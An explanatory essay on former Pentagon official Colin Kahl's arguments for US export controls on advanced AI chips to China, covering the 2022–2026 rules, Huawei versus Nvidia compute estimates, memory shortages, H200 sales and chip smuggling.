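# Colin Kahl's case for US semiconductor export controls on China

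## Who is Colin Kahl, and what do the export controls restrict?

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist and former Pentagon official who defends US export controls on advanced semiconductors for China. An export control is a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used such rules to keep China from buying the best chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines and software needed to make its own. Supporters say the controls slow China's military modernisation and protect the US lead in AI. Critics say they reduce US firms' sales and give China one more reason to build its own chip industry. Kahl has made his case in essays and interviews about the wider AI competition between the two countries, where chips are one of several subjects.

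Kahl earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2000. Under President Obama, he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for the Middle East and later national security adviser to Vice President Biden. From April 2021 to July 2023 he was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the defence secretary's principal adviser on national security and defence policy. He then returned to Stanford University, where he became director of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies on 1 January 2026, as he describes in *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*. The Brookings Institution's *Colin Kahl* also lists him as a senior adviser at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

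The Commerce Department issued the October 2022 rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, publicly explained the new policy in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Kahl sat on the National Security Council's Deputies' Committee, where senior officials from across the government prepare decisions for the cabinet and the president. But *Colin H. Kahl*, his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), credits him with the 2022 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and several agreements with allies, and does not mention the chip rules.

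When Kahl explained the Pentagon's China policy in public that autumn, he emphasized tools other than export controls. Four weeks after the rules appeared, in a conversation published as Brookings Institution's *The 2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), he called China the "pacing challenge," the only country with both the intention and, increasingly, the capability to reorder international politics, technologically as well as militarily. His answers there were about deterrence, from undersea forces to networks that keep working under attack. A few days later, speaking to reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2022), he brought up export controls when discussing Russia, saying he expected them to make it very difficult for Russia to rebuild its army.

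### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a package of several parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough for large AI models. A model's numbers move repeatedly from the memory to the logic die, both in training, when developers build the model from data, and in inference, when the finished model answers requests. If the memory is slow, the logic die sits idle until the data arrives. Kahl told Christopher Chivvis in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, that a good logic chip is of little use for training or inference if the model cannot hold enough in memory at once.

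The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips sold on the open market. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, much of it from the US firms Cadence and Synopsys. Neither company makes its own logic dies. They send the finished designs to a contract foundry, which makes chips for other firms. For the most advanced designs, that foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) put TSMC's share of the most advanced US-designed chips at 92 percent.

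The foundry builds the circuit on a disc of silicon, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch away or deposit material along the pattern. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. The better of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use 13.5 nanometres. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by exposing a layer several times with different patterns. This is called multi-patterning, and each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of a faulty chip.

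SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant, often one owned by TSMC, then mounts the memory and the logic die side by side on a shared base.

Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or countries control them that they can deny others access. The United States does not own most of these chokepoints, but it still has leverage over them. Foundries in Taiwan and memory plants in South Korea use American machinery and software, and US law can restrict the export of chips made with these tools, even when the chips are made abroad.

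### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The block on EUV machines is the oldest part of the current controls. It began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under pressure from the first Trump administration, let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. Kahl told Chivvis that China lacks this equipment because of controls that "started out of Trump", that Biden enforced and that were still in place in November 2025. He does not mention that the block relied on a Dutch licensing decision and so has depended on the Dutch government's consent from the start.

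The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. BIS put Huawei, a Chinese telecoms firm that also designs AI chips, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to extend this restriction to foreign factories. If a plant in Taiwan uses US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, those chips also need a US licence.

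The approach had gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a chronology for members of Congress, cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei also sold its Honor business, reportedly transferring some research teams and technology with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with US suppliers.

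In October 2022, the Biden administration extended its controls from particular companies to the whole of China. Part of the new policy, which barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, had become public on 1 September. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the confusion that followed until the full rules appeared on 7 October. The rules required a licence to sell any Chinese firm advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and its flagship, the H100, or the equipment to make advanced chips. Under the old approach, unlisted firms could still order the same chips that Huawei could not. The rules also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers, closed off the route through TSMC by extending the foreign direct product rule to advanced computing, and stopped Americans from supporting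 the production of certain chips in China without a licence. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal account of the rules, says they reached so far because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States and China had no substitute of equal quality. The rules caught Nvidia off guard, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

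The official reason for the controls was military. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, BIS wanted to deny China chips with potential military applications, supercomputers, and the ability to make advanced chips itself. Testifying to Congress for the bureau, Kendler (2023) pointed to the Chinese Communist Party's goal of building a "world class military" and overtaking the United States and its allies by dominating fields such as AI and semiconductors. On this view, commercial chips are linked to weapons through military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting commercial advances to military use. BIS had earlier waived licences for dual-use goods even for Chinese military firms, provided the goods were for non-military purposes. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese industrial policy obscures which organisations and functions are military, and US officials have had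 trouble inspecting buyers in China. A rule for the whole country spares officials much of the work of separating military buyers and uses from civilian ones.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason three weeks before the rules came out. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to seek "as large a lead as possible". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the controls as the main way to pursue that aim, with an effect that would build up over time. If the limit on what China may buy stays fixed while Nvidia's chips improve every year, the gap grows without any new rule. This aim goes further than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories, and a reader can accept the military rationale without accepting Sullivan's.

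**October 2023.** The first version of the chip rule had a flaw that Nvidia found within weeks. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a threshold for calculating speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule included the second threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. Nvidia cut the exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, left the calculating speed of its main products largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

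BIS took a year to respond. It replaced the test of chip-to-chip speed with two other measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the die. Limiting it stops a manufacturer from splitting one forbidden chip into several small permitted ones. The main threshold for total processing performance was 4,800. The H100 and H800 both come to about 16,000, so the new rule covered the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, at about 2,400.

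The same package required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of any company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there, so Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. It also covered Chinese design firms that use American software. Observers saw this as an attempt to stop them from sending advanced designs to foundries abroad.

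The H20 calculated slowly for its generation, but its fast memory made it good at inference. Chinese firms designing their own AI chips also needed such memory and could still buy it from abroad. In December 2024, weeks before leaving office, the Biden administration therefore restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all of China, along with advanced conventional memory chips and equipment for advanced packaging. The H20 itself remained on sale because the HBM rule was aimed at memory that Chinese firms would put beside their own logic dies. Some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

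The December rules also closed gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to these tools, so the United States could restrict tools made abroad, but it exempted countries with similar controls. It also added controls on multi-patterning, a technique that lets a foundry work without EUV, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. However, Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make its own HBM, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American equipment.

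The export controls deliberately left some trade open. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* names three aims behind the rules of 2022 and 2023: to deny China advanced AI chips, to prevent it from obtaining or making alternatives, and to limit the harm to US industry by letting sales of less advanced technology continue. Trade figures are consistent with the third aim. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by almost two-fifths, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, but remained large, and these figures exclude sales through other countries.

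The Trump administration loosened parts of this system in 2025 and eased the licensing of advanced chips for China on 14 January 2026, as JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) reports. It tightened the rules again in November 2026 by limiting remote access to US chips, which ABC News covers in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

### Kahl's writings on the AI competition

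Four texts from 2025 and early 2026 hold the main statements of Kahl's view. None of them takes the export controls as its subject.

- **January 2025:** Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* came out as Trump returned to office. Kahl calls for a coherent global strategy on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the subtitle urges Trump to build on Biden's work.
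- **July 2025:** Kahl wrote Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* with Jim Mitre of RAND. They count five races with China, of which the race to invent the most advanced AI is only one. In a shorter version, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they credit the American edge in that race partly to the chip controls and ask the government to enforce them strictly.
- **21 November 2025:** The Carnegie interview with Chivvis ranges over the whole US–China contest in AI. It has Kahl's most detailed remarks on chips, including EUV machines, memory and a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia.
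- **12 January 2026:** In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), again for Foreign Affairs, Kahl argues that the two countries may each end up leading in different parts of AI. He wrote it after Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers.

Kahl has continued to speak about China and technology since then. CISAC lists a podcast in which he and the Stanford scholar Amy Zegart discuss how countries compete through new technologies, and a Stanford panel on 17 October 2026 that covered the US–China relationship, biotechnology, democracy and two wars.

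## Why does Kahl think compute is the strongest US advantage?

Kahl's argument starts with what a country gains by leading in AI. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, he calls AI a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to any single weapon or product. He expects the countries that use it best to have the strongest economies, and those economies to produce better drugs, missiles, drones and ships. He also expects political influence to follow. AI companies may come to serve the world much as electric utilities do, so he cares whether people abroad use American models on American-designed chips or Chinese models on Chinese ones.

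Kahl expects that in war, AI will find patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts could read, and will recommend targets to commanders. US plans to deter an invasion of Taiwan also rely increasingly on thousands of cheap drones that act partly on their own. Some of this doesn't require a lead at the frontier. For example, a drone that steers itself to its target after jamming cuts off its pilot needs onboard vision software, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. Kahl and Mitre also concede that being first may not be decisive once capable models are easy to get, because the advantage then goes to whoever uses them best.

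Kahl wants a lead that lets the United States protect its own security, prosperity and way of life alongside China. Some China hawks, including his friend Matt Pottinger, hope to contain the Communist Party until it collapses, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless, since it could lead to a catastrophic war. China has about a fifth of humanity and a capable government, and he expects it to last. His aim is more limited than Sullivan's "as large a lead as possible", though he doesn't give a number in the interview for how large a lead would be enough.

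### Months in models, years in chips

Kahl judges a country's position at the frontier by how good its best models are and how much high-end compute it has for training and inference. The US lead in models has shrunk. Kahl said in November 2025 that a year or two earlier he would have put it at one or two years. He said the US was years ahead in chips and computing power. Two months later, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, he called compute the most significant US advantage because it lets American companies train larger models and supply the enormous amount of computing needed to answer their customers' requests. Feith (2026), another defender of the controls, similarly told the Senate Banking Committee that compute was likely to be the decisive factor.

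Later estimates are close to Kahl's. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, summarises the group's results from tracking where AI chips end up. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, gives figures for compute and models in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

| Date | Source | Compute, US against China | US lead in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Chivvis and Kahl | about 75% to 15% | probably six months |
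| January 2026 | *The Myth of the AI Race* | roughly 70% to 10% | no figure |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | 72% to about 10% | no figure |
| November 2026 | Hoover Institution | roughly 7 to 1 | six to nine months |

Kahl's two statements define US compute differently, so China did not actually lose a third of its share between them. His first figure for the United States covers compute that is either on American soil or run by the big American cloud companies, and his second covers compute that US firms control. The bank MUFG published a chart with the same 75 to 15 split in *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Epoch AI's October figure counts where chips have gone since 2022, including those China makes itself.

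### Huawei against Nvidia

Kahl compared Huawei with Nvidia to argue that the gap is years wide. He said Huawei would make several hundred thousand Ascend 910 chips in 2025, each 60 to 70 percent as good as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. He said Nvidia would ship 7 million chips in 2025, including millions of Blackwells, which he rated at two to four times as good as an H100.

Analysts compare such different chips by converting them to H100 equivalents. If "several hundred thousand" means 400,000, and each Ascend is worth 0.65 of an H100, Huawei's output is 260,000 H100 equivalents. If each of Nvidia's 7 million chips were worth only one H100, Nvidia would still have made 27 times as much compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts each B200 or B300 as 2.5 H100s. If half of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells at that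 rate and the rest equaled H100s, its total would be 12.25 million H100 equivalents, 47 times Huawei's.

Kahl's counts probably overstate the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. If all the Ascends were the better 910C model, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 of an H100, Huawei made about 608,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's total would then be 7 to 19 times as large, depending on how many of its chips were Blackwells.

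The gap has not closed since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half the calculations of an H100 on one common measure. Huawei made the 950's logic dies smaller than the 910C's, probably because large dies fail more often on a less mature production line.

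Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. One of its systems joins 384 chips, and it plans to ship another this year that joins up to 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that his colleagues in government assumed Huawei could link its chips without any loss. Even under that assumption, Huawei would have too few chips. Its software is a further handicap. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

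Some defenders of the controls overstate this comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. But a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is 88 million H100 equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Kahl made his comparison after Chivvis raised a warning from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the United States would lose the AI race to China unless it lifted regulations. Kahl granted that Huang must know things about Nvidia and Huawei that he himself did not, but said that on the public evidence it was "ridiculous" to claim that Huawei was close behind. Huang had also said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire thinks US policy encourages such claims. If Washington lets companies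 sell China only chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, a company that wants to sell better chips gains by praising its Chinese rivals. The production figures are a better reason to doubt Huang than this motive, which doesn't show that he is wrong.

Because of the gap, Kahl also thinks fear that China will soon overtake the United States is a poor reason to speed up AI development. He said the race would go "plenty fast" without any help. He does not expect it to slow down, because rivalry between the two governments and between the companies drives it, and he saw no chance of broad regulation passing under Trump and a Republican Congress. In his view, the controls therefore gain time, but he does not say at that point what the time is for. Elsewhere in the interview, he says Washington should prepare workers for AI that does their jobs and talk with Beijing about AI-assisted cyberattacks,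 biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

### The missing machines and the missing memory

Kahl argues that Huawei cannot catch up soon because China cannot make chips below seven nanometres without EUV machines and because US rules keep advanced HBM from China.

The seven-nanometre limit slightly understates what China can make. Such numbers name generations of chipmaking and no longer measure any part of the chip, so transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI classes the best process in mass production at SMIC, Huawei's foundry, as between five and seven nanometres. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. SMIC achieves this density by multi-patterning. Barath Harithas notes in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that SMIC had already surprised experts by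 reaching seven nanometres in 2022.

Harithas also cites reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and that SMIC will stay at about half TSMC's density until then. So Kahl's exact number is wrong, but China is still behind for the reason he gives.

However, the lack of EUV does not limit how many logic dies China can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. SMIC would have to stop making smartphone chips to do so, but the estimate suggests that something other than the lack of EUV is holding Huawei back in the short run.

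Kahl's second reason is memory. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total use a slower, cheaper kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. These firms had stored more than 10 million stacks before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei was still relying largely on stockpiled HBM when Kahl praised the HBM rule in November 2025, so the rule is only now starting to constrain the company.

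The memory shortage may not stay this severe for long. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as they can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from about 3 times to 9, partly because TSMC can make denser chips. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. On this forecast, the memory shortage is the main limit on Huawei at first, and the lack of EUV, which Kahl names alongside HBM, matters more later. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

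### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

China has a seventh as much compute as the United States but is only six to nine months behind in AI, a smaller gap than one would expect if compute mattered as much as Kahl argues. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claims is comparable to the best American models. McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. Kahl himself wrote in January that the difference between Chinese and American models was already marginal for everyday work such as drafting, translation and routine code.

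One explanation, from Harithas, is that a country can build a frontier model without having the most chips, as long as one laboratory has enough of them. He judged that China could already assemble 100,000 chips for a single project, as many as the largest American training runs then used, and might later manage 300,000 to 500,000.

The largest Chinese sites that outsiders can identify are well short of that. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in the country. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimated how much power its buildings can use by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They put its computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, has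 about 14 times their estimate and eight times the top of their range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for the site in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Harithas warned that China might hide large clusters inside industrial parks or spread a training run over several data centres, and satellite images could miss both.

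Chinese engineers also get more out of each chip. Harithas points out that today's models need so much compute partly because researchers designed them around the hardware they had, and a more efficient design would make the controls matter less. But American laboratories can copy efficient methods, and they have more chips to run them on. Efficiency therefore narrows the gap permanently only if Chinese laboratories keep their methods secret or if extra compute stops making models better.

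Distillation probably explains more. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Wang says it has helped Chinese engineers stay close to American laboratories. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were using distillation without permission and closing the gap fast. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time and would gain from weaker competitors. Still, distillation fits the pattern well, because a laboratory that learns from a stronger model can follow closely but needs someone else to build that model first.

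Chinese laboratories also use American chips, some of them smuggled and many rented in data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year. Counts of the chips in China exclude rented capacity abroad, so national shares overstate how short of compute the laboratories are.

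According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, Washington and the American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time in November 2026. He estimates the US lead at nine months, up from a previous range of three to six months. If the restrictions hold, the next Chinese models will test Kahl's argument better than earlier ones did, because their makers will have less access to American technology.

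Companies also need compute to serve their models. A company with few chips may train an excellent model but be unable to serve many customers with it, which is why Kahl counts the cost of answering requests as part of the American advantage. Wang thinks compute is nearly the only advantage China lacks. He notes that China has added almost 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, and has more researchers.

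### One race out of five

Kahl limits the argument himself. The five races that he and Mitre count are these:

1. to invent the most advanced AI;
2. to put it to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
3. to put it to use across the economy;
4. to build the AI infrastructure that other countries rely on;
5. a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both sides should avoid.

In their summary, Kahl and Mitre credit the chip controls only in the first. For the second, they want a closer partnership between government and AI companies. For the third, they want tax credits and grants for AI in industry and retraining for workers who lose their jobs.

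The third race worries Kahl most. In the Chivvis and Kahl interview, he said that China installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. These figures mostly reflect how automated Chinese factories are becoming, not how good their AI is, because many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. But a country with that many robots has more places to use better AI when it arrives. Kahl fears a future in which American companies sell the world its AI services while China uses AI to make most of the world's goods.

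The controls may even push China in that direction. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to the constraints on their industry and partly to Beijing's policy. Kahl, however, warns in *The Myth of the AI Race* that selling China high-end American chips would help its companies put AI into machines and factories. If he is right, the controls also slow China somewhat in the third race, but they don't add robots to American factories.

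## How does Kahl judge chip sales to China, and what about smuggling?

Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that selling China high-end American AI chips is dangerous. He has said much less about smuggling. Both sales and smuggling are relevant to his claim that the controls give the United States time, because a Chinese laboratory can train the same model on a licensed chip as on a smuggled one.

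### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the rules, halting exports in April 2025 of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with the 2023 limits. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it let Nvidia and AMD export a range of AI chips to China in return for a 15 percent payment to the government. That deal is the subject of CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025). Kahl did not mention the H20 when he spoke to Chivvis that November.

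In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25 percent fee, as Babic and Wong recount in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20, and it has more memory than either.

Kahl was counting on China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and had told Chivvis that Trump was upholding the restrictions on its sale. However, every H200 comes with 141 gigabytes of it attached. Huawei can't easily move that memory to its own chips, but a Chinese company that runs its models on H200s doesn't depend on Huawei's supply of memory.

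In mid-January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to match. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such applications, but now they review each one individually. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists some of the conditions: assurances about US supply and security, third-party testing, and safeguards against remote use of the chips by prohibited parties. An American licence covers only the export, and China decides separately whether to let the chips in.

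For months almost no H200s reached China. On 24 February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

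Those 20,000 chips equal about 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A far larger stock may be waiting in Hong Kong. EconoTimes wrote in November that about 600,000 H200s were there, equal to two-thirds of Huawei's expected 2026 output, but the article gives no source for the number. Six companies would each have to use their full allowance of 100,000 to reach it, and sales on that scale would have brought Nvidia billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with its August forecast.

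### Two powers with different strengths

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl expects American companies to keep their lead in the most advanced AI services even if H200 sales to China go ahead. He objects to the sales because he fears they will help Chinese companies gain ground elsewhere, by spreading slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and by building AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

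Kahl calls the result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity," meaning that two countries dominate AI but each leads in a different part of it. In the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow built the same kinds of weapons and could compare their arsenals directly. If Kahl is right, the United States could have the best models and still depend on China for manufactured goods, or find that much of the world runs on Chinese software. He therefore wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while talking to China about the risks they share.

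Chips probably affect this outcome because they are scarce. A Chinese company with few chips has to choose between training its next model, answering customers' requests and developing software for robots, but with more chips it can do all three. The American lead in compute is so large that 100,000 extra H200s would hardly change it, but they could greatly help a company offer cheap AI services in Asia or Africa.

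The sales would speed up an existing trend. China already led in industrial robots, and Kahl told Chivvis that it was already offering poorer countries "good enough" models and chips. He claims only that the sales make a divided outcome more likely.

So far they have given this effect little chance to appear. If it does, it may appear first outside China, because Beijing wants ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s off the mainland. There the chips could serve foreign customers directly, and could also train models for use in Chinese factories, since a finished model is easy to move.

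### Would sales keep China dependent?

Advocates of chip sales to China argue that the United States is safer if China uses American chips. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, measured success by market share and said the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology. Kahl and Mitre quote him without expressing disagreement when they discuss the race to supply other countries. Kahl disagrees with the advocates over whether China should be one of the customers.

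Supporters of chip sales argue that selling to China helps Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips. Sales also keep Chinese engineers writing code for Nvidia's software, and the longer they do so, the more work it takes to switch. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips shows how hard switching can be. If DeepSeek buys from Nvidia, Huawei also loses revenue and a demanding user who would find faults in its products. A ban, they argue, forces China's best AI companies to help Huawei improve. CSIS's *Export Controls* takes this position in part, arguing that the controls have led China to accelerate an unprecedented drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and it opposes expanding them.

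Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the 2022 rules, rejects this reasoning. In remarks published by his law firm, Covington (2026), he said American technology would only be a foundation for China's own AI stack, because Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to build their models and services, then replace the chips when they could. He also thought Nvidia had plenty of other markets.

Huawei's supply problems further weaken the argument for selling. An Nvidia sale hurts Huawei only if Huawei could have sold a chip instead. Huawei is short of memory, so it can probably sell every AI chip it makes, and for now an Nvidia H200 adds to China's compute without displacing a Huawei Ascend. That could change by 2028 if Chinese memory makers expand as fast as Epoch AI expects, so the case for selling may be stronger then than it is today.

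Beijing's conduct is a better test, because China can become dependent on US chips only if its government allows it. According to the Financial Times story, Chinese officials wanted the H200s kept outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) concludes that the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made ones had already taken over the home market.

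Beijing also kept pursuing self-sufficiency when American chips were easy to get. In 2024 China imported more than a million H20s and launched a new phase of its state chip fund, which a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation puts at roughly $47.5 billion. The fund dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. China's drive for self-sufficiency therefore has deeper causes than the controls, though they may well have sped it up. The US also suspended H20 sales and then allowed them again within three months, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to doubt any American promise of supply.

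Advocates of sales can correctly reply that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips and that Beijing has to hold them back, which suggests that the companies depend on Nvidia to some extent. But the government can overrule them. It can allow H200 imports when Huawei falls short and block them when Huawei recovers, so China gets extra compute when it most needs it and Huawei keeps its customers. On this evidence, Kahl and Estevez have the stronger argument about dependence. Kahl's own fear is harder to test while Beijing allows so few sales.

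### How many chips leak?

Kahl has said little on record about evasion. Besides strict enforcement, he and Mitre want stronger security at American laboratories and data centres to prevent espionage. A smuggled chip adds a little to China's compute, while a thief who stole a frontier model would avoid the whole cost of training it and need chips only to run it.

Kahl gives no figure for smuggling. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that 100,000 controlled chips reached China through the black market in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with him. According to the same summary, Nvidia legally sold a million H20s there that year. By the measure BIS uses, an H20 has 15 percent of an H100's calculating speed, so a million of them equal 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s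 or similar, China gained more computing power in 2024 from permitted sales than from smuggling, and the choice of which chips to permit mattered at least as much as enforcement.

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. An opinion article in CyberScoop contrasts his denials with the following spring, when federal prosecutors charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes two cases. In the larger, worth $2.5 billion, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues of using false documents to divert servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smaller involves orders for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

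These figures allow a rough check on Fist's estimate. The 750 servers cost about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, or nearly 90,000 chips if each server holds eight. The prosecutors still have to prove their case, the alleged scheme ran across two years, and some of the servers may never have reached China. But if one group handled close to that many chips, Fist's estimate of 100,000 for the whole country in 2024 is not an exaggeration and may be too low.

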